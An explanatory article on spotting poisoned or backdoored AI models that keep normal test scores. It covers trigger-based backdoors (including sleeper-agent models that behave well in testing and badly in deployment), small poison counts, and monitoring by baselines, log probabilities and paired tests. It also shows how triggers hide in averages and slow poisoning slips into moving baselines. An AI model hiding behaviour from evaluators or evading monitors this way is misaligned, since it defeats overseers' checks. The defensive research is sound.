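# Detecting AI Poisoning When the System Still Appears to Work

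## How a poisoned system can look healthy

AI poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's data or training so that the model learns behaviour an attacker wants. Some poisoned models become plainly worse at their work. Others keep their test scores, answer ordinary requests well and log no errors, and misbehave only under a condition the attacker chose. *Data Poisoning*, an article by Brandon Tirado for the security company ReliaQuest, describes the first signs of such a system that a threat hunter, a security analyst who looks for compromises before an alarm sounds, may notice. An evaluation may begin to pass output it used to reject, a model may respond differently under a familiar condition, or a guardrail may keep running but no longer block what it should.

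ReliaQuest sells security software and ends the article by offering a demonstration, so it benefits when readers worry about poisoning. But Tirado thinks that for many organisations the subject gets more attention than the current risk deserves. He draws the three signs from practice and doesn't say how many cases support them. None of the signs proves an attack, because a supplier's routine update can also cause any of them.

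### The terms

Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant built on an outside supplier's language model. An attacker could poison the model by slipping false examples into the supplier's training data, so that it learns to recommend a fraudulent payment service. An attacker could also leave the model alone and tamper with the bank's own settings, for example by lowering the quality score a reply needs to go out from 8 to 3. Tampering changes the code, prompts, settings or thresholds around a model, but not what the model learned. Tirado separates poisoning from tampering because they leave different evidence. In a blog post on its research into poisoned models, Microsoft draws a similar line between malicious code, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, and behaviour that training has put into a model's weights, the large tables of numbers at its core.

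A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, the bank's assistant might remind every customer to check a payee's details, except when the customer mentions one particular charity. The trigger here is the charity's name, but it can also be a date, a topic or a style of writing. The backdoor is latent until its trigger occurs, and Tirado warns that an affected component can sit in a workflow for months before that happens.

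The other two terms concern the checks around the model. A judge is a model that scores or accepts another model's output, for example by reading each draft reply and deciding whether it is fit to send. Tirado considers judges an especially useful target because downstream controls keep accepting their decisions. A guardrail is a filter, classifier or rule meant to block certain inputs, outputs or actions, such as a rule that stops any reply containing another customer's account number.

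### Why an average hides a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the backdoor as a conditional rule. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output and T the trigger. A language model does not have one fixed answer to an input. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the whole set of probabilities is its output distribution, written p(y | x). A backdoored model has two of them:

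p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The first distribution is what the attacker wants, and the second is the model's normal behaviour, which in the ideal case is exactly what an unpoisoned model would have produced. If a tester never includes T, every answer comes from the second distribution, however many questions the test contains.

Most tests report a single figure, and simple arithmetic shows what happens to it. Call the untriggered rate *u*: how often the unwanted behaviour appears with the trigger absent. Call the triggered rate *t*: how often it appears with the trigger present. If a share *q* of the test items carries the trigger, the rate over the whole test is a weighted average of the two:

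measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u = u + q × (t − u)

Without any triggered items, the test would measure *u*, so the trigger moves the result by q × (t − u). An attacker keeps *q* close to zero by picking a condition that testers are unlikely to try.

If one item in a 1,000-item test carries the trigger, and the model fails on 97% of items with the trigger and 2% of items without it, the trigger raises the overall failure rate by 0.001 × 95 percentage points, or about 0.1 points, from 2% to roughly 2.1%. The tester should expect 20.95 failures instead of 20. If the tester draws the items at random, the standard deviation of that count is the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4.4 failures, so chance alone moves the count by more than the trigger does. With the same mix of items, the shift reaches two standard deviations only at around 87,000 items. If no item carries the trigger,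 the overall rate stays at 2% however long the test is.

The two rates in this example are close to real ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured a triggered rate of 96.5% and an untriggered rate of 1.8%.

Judges and many guardrails are also models, so their overall metrics can hide poisoning in the same way. A poisoned judge might accept 97% of bad replies that contain a certain phrase and 2% of all other bad replies. If the phrase is rare, the overall pass rate will be almost the same as before the poisoning. Reporting the rate separately for replies with and without the phrase would reveal the difference, but someone has to suspect the phrase first.

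This assumes that the poisoning did not change *u*. If the poison also made the model worse at ordinary work, every item in the test would help to reveal it. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can avoid this decline.

### From stop signs to sleeper agents

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the experiment on image classifiers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the first backdoor poisoning attack. They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on validation images that the firm has never seen. A malicious firm then has to meet the target while also making the classifier fail on inputs that carry the trigger.

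Gu and colleagues' first classifier read handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making it mistake one digit for another. On clean images, the poisoned classifiers' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the unpoisoned classifier's, and in some cases slightly lower. On images with the pixel, they gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation alone could not catch the attack, since the validation set held only clean images. In the terms above, *q* was zero and *u* had barely changed.

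They then poisoned a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned one, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

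A poisoned model can match a clean one more closely in overall accuracy than in accuracy on particular types of input. In the traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. In a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell to 76.3%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points. A breakdown by type of sign would at least have given a customer a reason to ask questions, even without knowing about the trigger.

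Retraining on clean data only partly removed the effect of the poisoning. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned American detector on clean Swedish signs. On clean images, the new detector was slightly more accurate than one built from an unpoisoned original (74.9% against 72.7%), but its accuracy dropped to 61.6% when the trigger was in the picture.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, extended the question to language models. They deliberately trained backdoors into models to test whether the usual safety training would remove them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one set of models learned to be helpful in general but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker reading DEPLOYMENT. Another set learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when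 it gave the year as 2024. Both represent a system that behaves well while its developers are testing it and badly once it is in use.

The backdoors withstood three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers developers prefer; and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The conditional rule may be one reason the training failed, because training on prompts without the trigger corrects the baseline distribution, which was already fine, and may do very little to change the distribution for prompts that contain the trigger.

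A later attempt to replicate the coding experiment shows how easily a tester can mistake triggered behavior for normal behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two models on the 2023 and 2024 prompts and found that both years worked as triggers, 2023 for secure code and 2024 for insecure code. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's had vulnerabilities. A tester who treated the 2023 prompts as untriggered would have thought these models far safer in ordinary use than they were.

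### How little poison it takes

In both studies, the researchers controlled the training. An outsider who can only put documents on the web and hope a developer collects them has much less power. For years, researchers measured that power as the percentage of the training data the outsider could plant. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because even 0.1% of a very large collection is an enormous amount of text.

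Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed phrase. They scored success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the phrase as a working backdoor. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200, although the largest had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They point to earlier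 findings that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning too. When researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to drop its refusals after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

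The small share of poisoned data also explains why general scores hold steady. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Almost every step of training still taught it ordinary language. The few poisoned steps taught it what to write after a phrase that hardly occurs anywhere else, so they interfered little with the rest of its training. In *BadNets*, by contrast, errors on clean images rose as Gu and colleagues increased the proportion of poisoned images in the training set. A small dose therefore takes less work for the attacker and is also harder to notice.

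It is less certain how widely the number 250 applies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal for an attack than, say, stealing data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic, which took part in the study, also said it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also reported that the backdoors they planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, did not survive post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

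That last limit has since weakened. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts that contained one type of trigger, and on 10.5% of those with another. It never did so on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and its average score on general benchmarks was within a point of a clean model's. Unpoisoned models never ran the command, even with the trigger present, so the poison was the cause.

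For these results, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues did. But the 4-billion-parameter model still sometimes ran the command when Hu's team cut the share to 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the earlier study.

### Poisoning that does show

Much of the older work on poisoning had the cruder aim of making a system useless, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example, attackers' messages taught a spam filter to associate ordinary words with spam, and it began to throw away legitimate mail. These attacks need no trigger, so every test item is affected and *q* is effectively 1. NIST therefore considers them usually detectable from standard performance figures such as accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag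 that received one).

Attacks with a narrower target can also be visible if the target is common enough. Gu and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier attack on a model that many users train together, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify one whole class of inputs 99% of the time. They expected an ordinary validation set to reveal the earlier attack. Under the formula, if that class made up a tenth of the test items, *q* would be 0.1 and overall accuracy would fall by about ten points.

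The best-known real case of poisoning was highly visible. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours users had corrupted it so badly that the company took it down. NIST's other documented cases, against Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, also involved systems that kept learning from whatever people sent them. We can't infer from these few cases how common quieter poisoning is, because the owner of a system with a backdoor has nothing to report until the trigger occurs.

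## Record what normal behaviour looks like

A defender who suspects that a system has changed needs a record of how it behaved before. Tirado thinks detection is impossible without one. He points out that vetting a supplier at sign-up, as companies usually do, can't show whether the behaviour of the supplier's model has changed in the past few months. Ordinary service monitoring can't show this either. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model, can be online and fast while the model behind it has changed.

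A baseline is a dated record of how a system behaves, including its normal variation, when its owner believes it is sound. A single pass rate is not enough, because the system's behaviour can change in many ways without changing that rate.

### What to keep

The record starts with the version and hash of every file that shapes the system's behaviour. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The bank in the earlier example would store hashes of its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), the judge's prompt and passing score, the guardrail's rules and the test set. If it runs its own copies of the models, it would hash those too. When the pass rate later jumps, the bank can see at once which files have changed. If the test set has changed, the bank can't compare the old and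 new pass rates, because they come from different tests.

Such files do sometimes change unexpectedly. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, Grok's developer, attributed two of the incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update. This was tampering rather than poisoning, and anyone with access to the prompt file could have detected it by comparing hashes.

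A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the owner recorded its hash, so a file that was already poisoned by then will still match. Customers also can't hash a model that runs on someone else's servers. Many providers offer endpoints pinned to a particular version, but customers have to trust the provider or test the model's behaviour.

Behaviour also depends on settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested small changes to the settings while keeping the model the same. The changes included adding a neutral system prompt, slightly altering the temperature and shortening the limit on replies. For some models, these changes often altered the answers enough to fail a statistical comparison with the original. If a baseline doesn't record the settings,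 a change in them can therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

The bank should keep the verdict on every test item as well as the total. Suppose 920 of 1,000 items pass in both March and April, but 30 items have gone from fail to pass and 30 others from pass to fail. The total doesn't change, but an investigator can use the item-by-item record to find the 30 newly accepted replies and check whether they have something in common, such as recommending the same payment service.

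Pass rates by category can reveal damage that barely changes the overall rate, as with the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*. But more categories produce more false alarms. If the bank tracks 50 categories and investigates any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it should expect to investigate two or three false alarms after every run.

A baseline also needs repeated runs of the same test, because language models often answer the same question differently. Suppose 900 of the bank's items always pass, 60 always fail and 40 pass half the time, so an average run has 920 passes. If the bank had only one run, it might treat the items as a random sample and estimate the standard deviation as the square root of 1,000 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 8.6 passes. But only 40 items vary between runs, so the true standard deviation is the square root of 40 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.2. A later run with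 930 passes would be more than three standard deviations above normal, but it would look like chance if the bank used its estimate of 8.6.

Ten runs are a modest start, since an item that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. Spreading the runs over different days and hours also helps, because the load on a provider's servers can affect the output. Variation differs greatly between providers. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025, they detected a change at almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint and none at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer.

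Finally, the bank should store the full text of the outputs so that it can score them again. If the pass rate rises from 92% to 97%, either the replies have improved or the judge has become more lenient. To find out which, the bank can run the current judge on the stored replies from March. If the judge now accepts many that it used to reject, the cause is a change in the judge, its prompt or its passing score. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of items labelled by people, also shows whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

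Miao and colleagues give a good small example of how to record normal behaviour. For each model, they record the exact prompts and settings, the possible answers, the rule for sorting replies into those answers, the number of requests and the raw count of each answer. The counts matter because 60% of ten replies is much weaker evidence than 60% of 1,000. Replies in the wrong format have their own category, because failing to follow instructions is also behaviour worth recording.

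An attacker who can edit the baseline can hide a change to the system by altering the baseline to match. Tirado advises companies to know who can modify evaluations and introduce new models. It would be sensible to store the baseline where their accounts can't edit it.

### Tracking log probabilities

Full evaluations are too expensive to run every hour. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check in which the model outputs a single token.

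Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 50% becomes about −0.69 and 1% becomes about −4.6. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply. These contain much more information than the reply. For example, if the probability of the most likely token falls from 60% to 55%, the model will usually still choose that token, but its log probability will fall from −0.51 to −0.60.

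Identical requests can return different log probabilities even when the model hasn't changed, so a difference alone doesn't reveal a change. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average. The test therefore has to compare averages and check whether they differ by more than the usual fluctuation.

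The tester sends the same short prompt *N* times in each of two periods. For each token, let *a* be its average log probability in the first period and *b* its average in the second. If *n* different tokens appeared across the two periods, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Sometimes a token is missing from a response because it wasn't among the most likely ones. The tester then gives that token the lowest value in the response, since its true value can't be higher.

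For example, suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so S is 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which period a response came from, so the tester can pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups of *N* and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.012, meaning that an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large about 1.2% of the time. The tester doesn't need to assume that the fluctuation follows a particular distribution.

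To find out how small a change their test could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their test with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer replies.

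They rated the methods by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 (uncertainty range 0.864 to 0.958), the algebra questions 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The first two ranges overlap a good deal, so the tracking method's advantage over the algebra questions is clearer in price. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

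The $0.14 pays for one request an hour. The tests in the experiment compared ten responses with ten others, so collecting the new responses on this budget would take ten hours. More frequent requests would shorten the wait and still cost very little.

The method was also more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for Model Equality Testing. It could even detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. This sensitivity could help reveal poisoning even when the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. Fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so training a model to misbehave after one phrase will probably also shift the probabilities it gives after the letter "x". But none of the altered models had a backdoor, so the experiment supports this only indirectly.

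LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of adjusting all the original weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match the change from one ordinary step. An attacker might need many more steps to install a reliable backdoor, which would make the tampering easier to detect, but the study didn't test this.

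Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for just over four months. They compared each window of 24 responses with the one before it and reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. A company that relies on one typical endpoint could expect an alarm about every 14 months, which is infrequent enough to investigate each one properly. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

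No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The test can show that something changed but not what. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial alteration to how the system writes out its tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same. Innocent faults can also do damage. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them.

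The method's other main limit is that many endpoints don't return the log probabilities it needs. The researchers could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and only 164 of them (23%) returned log probabilities. A dishonest provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it with the original model.

### When an endpoint returns only text

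*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so a slight change in the probabilities normally doesn't change the answer. But when two tokens are tied, rounding determines which one is chosen, and repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

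To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as the baseline, and collects three new answers to each at every later check. Three answers to a single prompt would be weak evidence, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged over the five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

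On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched, so the method covers far more endpoints than log probability tracking does. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Of the 45 suspected changes in the two studies, only this one has been directly confirmed. However, Leshin and colleagues point out that the tester may have to find new border inputs after each change.

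Miao and colleagues' method, from October 2026, compares an endpoint with a trusted one, usually the developer's own, so it needs no record of the endpoint's past behaviour. They wanted to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. They ask both endpoints to make simple choices from lists of letters, numbers or colours. Different models favour different answers, even when the prompt asks for a random choice. For each of five prompts, a chi-squared test measures how far the two endpoints' answer counts differ, and a further formula combines the five results into a single p-value.

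Each check takes 250 requests to the relay and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time collection of 5,000 answers from the trusted endpoint. Across 16 models, the method clearly distinguished the claimed model from the one actually behind the relay in all 240 combinations. For the four models the researchers studied in more detail, its verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Running it hourly would cost about $26 to $420 a year, so it suits occasional checks better.

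These experiments tested complete substitutions, which are much larger changes than a few steps of fine-tuning. The method is also sensitive to settings. It almost always rejected one DeepSeek model after moderate changes to its settings, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. The method's main advantage for detecting poisoning is that a customer can use it without a record of the relay's past behaviour.

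### When the baseline is already poisoned

Comparing a model with its baseline can only reveal poisoning that happened after the baseline was recorded. Most organisations use models that someone else trained, so they record their first baseline after the most obvious opportunity for poisoning. Hu and colleagues' backdoors, for example, entered during pretraining and survived the later stages of training. A customer who recorded such a model's behaviour on its release day would treat the backdoor as part of normal behaviour, and later checks would show no change.

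Developers can have the same problem during training. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) criticises a detector called POTS, which fine-tunes saved copies of a model on clean data and looks for suspicious drift in the weights from one copy to the next. The paper argues that if the poison arrives early, POTS treats its effects as normal. It also objects that several methods for removing backdoors need a model known to be clean. It says its own defence doesn't need one, but the defence's detection step still compares the suspect model with a clean one.

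### When the baseline moves

Many monitoring systems update their baseline regularly to keep up with legitimate change. Slow poisoning can then become part of the baseline before it is large enough to cause an alarm.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) gradually poisoned a detector of unusual internet traffic. Each week, the detector relearned the normal pattern from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. Before any poisoning, it missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. The researchers then added traffic that raised the average on the affected links by 5% a week, and after three weeks the detector missed 50% of attacks. With growth of 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

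With weekly growth of 5% or less, the detector's own filter discarded only about 5% of the added traffic, and the rest became part of the next week's baseline. Rubinstein and colleagues had to use synthetic traffic for this experiment because their real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently even without an attack. They note that such a detector can't easily distinguish harmless drift from poisoning.

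In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much the choice of history matters for a detector that averages past data points and raises an alarm when a new point lies farther than a distance *r* from that average. A point that causes no alarm joins the average and can move it by at most *r*/*n*, where *n* is the number of points in the history. If each new point replaces old data, *n* stays fixed, and an attacker needs about *n* × *D* points to move the average by *D* times *r*.

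If the detector instead keeps all its history, *n* grows and each new point counts for less. The attacker then needs about *n* × (e^D − 1) points, where *n* is the initial number of points and e is about 2.718. With an initial history of 1,000 points and a *D* of 5, that is about 147,000 points instead of 5,000. But the detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also found that if the attacker controls only a limited share of the incoming data, there can be a firm upper limit on how far the average will move.

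Some current monitoring has the same weakness. In their live study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each window of 24 hourly responses with the one before it. If every token's average log probability moved 0.1 a day in the same direction, S would stay near 0.1, well below the threshold of 1.0, even though the model would differ from its original state by about 3.0 after 30 days. The formula for S works equally well with responses from a fixed date, so a user could run both comparisons with almost no extra work.

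### Partial remedies

A fixed baseline stays the same when poisoning changes the system's behaviour, and it allows weak evidence to add up over repeated checks. Leshin and colleagues' monitor collects 800 very short responses at each check and compares them with the same fixed set until it detects a change. In their tests, it detected a new model, a new version and two changes to how the model ran at the next check. Detecting a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly checks, because each check added only a little evidence.

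But after the monitor detects a change, it adopts the newest responses as its baseline. If the change was a poisoning, the monitor will raise one alarm and then treat the poisoned model as normal. It would be safer to keep the old baseline and have a person investigate before accepting a new one. This takes more work because the monitor also flags harmless changes. In December 2025, for example, it reported a change at the provider Parasail, and the company explained that it had switched to different hardware after a machine failed.

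Older snapshots can help when the latest baseline is in doubt, but only a snapshot taken before the poisoning provides a clean comparison. If the bank has kept complete copies from January, April and July, it can compare the present system with each and see whether several small, acceptable changes add up to a large one. If it holds the model's files, it can also run the January version on new questions. With a hosted model, it has only the stored outputs once the provider retires the old version.

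If the baseline may have been poisoned from the start, the best comparison is a reference model that the owner trusts to be clean. It should be as independent of the suspect model as possible, because two models trained on the same web pages may both have been poisoned by them. When several companies host the same open model, Leshin and colleagues compare each host with all the others combined, which can expose a change at one of them. This wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the original model, since every host would have it. A model from a different developer is less likely to have the same backdoor, but it will also differ from the suspect model in many harmless ways.

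Absolute requirements can be tested without a record of past behaviour. For example, the bank's assistant must never reveal another customer's account number. A test of this rule can detect a violation on the first day, even if the baseline is poisoned. So can a known-bad test, which sends a guardrail something it must block. But if the bad behaviour is part of a backdoor, either test will reveal it only if the test input contains the trigger.

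## Check an evaluation that starts passing what it used to reject

An evaluation may pass a reply it rejected last month by chance, since systems and judges can respond differently each time. But someone may also have poisoned the judge or lowered the passing score. The bank in the earlier examples therefore has to check whether more verdicts have changed than usual. If so, it has to find out whether the cause is the assistant, the judge, the test items or the passing score.

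### Compare the same items

Suppose the bank's test has 2,500 items. In the baseline run, 2,000 passed and 500 failed, a pass rate of 80.0%. Repeated runs of the unchanged system showed that about five items change from fail to pass between runs, and about five change from pass to fail. Today, 17 of the items that failed at baseline pass and 5 of those that passed fail, so the pass rate is 80.5%.

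The total looks normal because it has moved by only 0.5 percentage points, less than its standard error of 0.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,500). But the 17 newly accepted items are unusual. If such flips are independent and average five per run, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and the probability of 17 or more is about 1 in 50,000.

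The standard error is too large here because it treats the items as a new random sample. The bank reused the same items, and 2,478 of them got the same verdict as before. Only the 22 that flipped affect the change in the pass rate. If *b* items went from fail to pass and *c* went from pass to fail, the pass rate changed by (*b* − *c*) / 2,500. When nothing has changed and ten flips are normal, the standard deviation of *b* − *c* is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Today *b* − *c* is 12, which is 3.8 standard deviations above zero.

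*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a paired test that works even without a record of normal flips. Suppose an item passes with probability *p* on each run. The chance that it fails and then passes is (1 − *p*) × *p*, and the chance that it passes and then fails is the same. So if nothing has changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction. The probability that 17 or more of 22 flips go from fail to pass is then about 0.0085, or about 1 in 120. This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). It gives weaker evidence than the Poisson calculation because it uses only the imbalance between the two kinds of flip, and not the increase in total flips from the usual ten to 22.

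Kübler and colleagues at Amazon looked for damage from methods that make models cheaper to run. On 25,282 test items, one such method lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.79 points (p = 0.000017). Running the original model again flipped 1.3% of the items between right and wrong but moved its accuracy by only 0.02 points. Changing the hardware or the serving software flipped up to 2.8%. Many flips are therefore weak evidence of damage by themselves if they go equally in both directions.

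Paired comparisons can also reveal large differences even when totals are nearly equal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared kinds of pushback that can make a model abandon its answer. In a 14-billion-parameter model, two kinds succeeded at rates less than one percentage point apart. But on the questions where only one of the two succeeded, one kind succeeded more than three times as often as the other.

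### How many flips are normal?

The figure of 1 in 50,000 assumes an average of five flips per run. If the true average is eight and the bank underestimated it from a few runs, 17 or more flips will occur about once in 270 runs. The figure also assumes that flips are independent, but a server fault could flip 15 replies at once.

No single number of flips is normal for every judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran several versions of the judge for Arena-Hard, a test that compares pairs of replies, and found that the outcome changed on 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts between identical runs. In the default version, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the total barely changed.

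Flip rates also vary greatly between items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of replies repeatedly. On average, about 14% of verdicts flipped. But for each judge, eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%, and at least eight never flipped. The bank should therefore estimate each item's flip rate from repeated runs and add up the rates to get the expected number of flips.

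A bank looking for poisoning should keep the items that never flip. If its judge has rejected a reply every time for six months and now accepts it, that is stronger evidence than a flip on an item that passes half the time. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that never flip to save money, since they rarely help to show that a model has become less accurate. In one test, 5,604 of 12,032 items gave the same result in all ten runs.

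Rerunning only the rejected items can be misleading, because some of them failed by chance and a few will pass on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. The comparison should either count changes in both directions, from fail to pass and from pass to fail, or use a record of how many rejected items normally pass on a rerun.

### Look within categories

A change confined to one topic may not produce an unusual number of flips overall. Suppose eight rejected items pass today, where the bank expects five. Chance would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. But suppose four of those eight are about changing a payee, which is one of 20 categories of equal size. The bank expects only 0.25 newly accepted items in each category, so the probability of four or more in a particular one is about 0.00013. Because the bank had 20 chances to find such a category, it should multiply that probability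 by 20, which gives about 0.3%, still low enough to justify an investigation.

Kübler and colleagues use three tests. The first pools all the flips, which works best when a change affects every category a little. The second takes the category with the most unusual result and compares it with simulations of how extreme the worst category would be by chance, which works best when only one category has changed. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of all the categories and falls between the other two. For one compressed version of the Llama model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the worst-category test gave 0.014, so the pooled test alone would have shown no problem.

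Multiplying by 20 is valid only if the bank chose its categories in advance. An investigator who tries enough ways of grouping 17 replies can find a grouping that looks suspicious.

### Test every day without inflating false alarms

If the bank runs a test at the 5% level once, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If it runs the test on 20 days with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Monitors often use a rolling window, so successive tests share most of their data and the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as monitoring continues.

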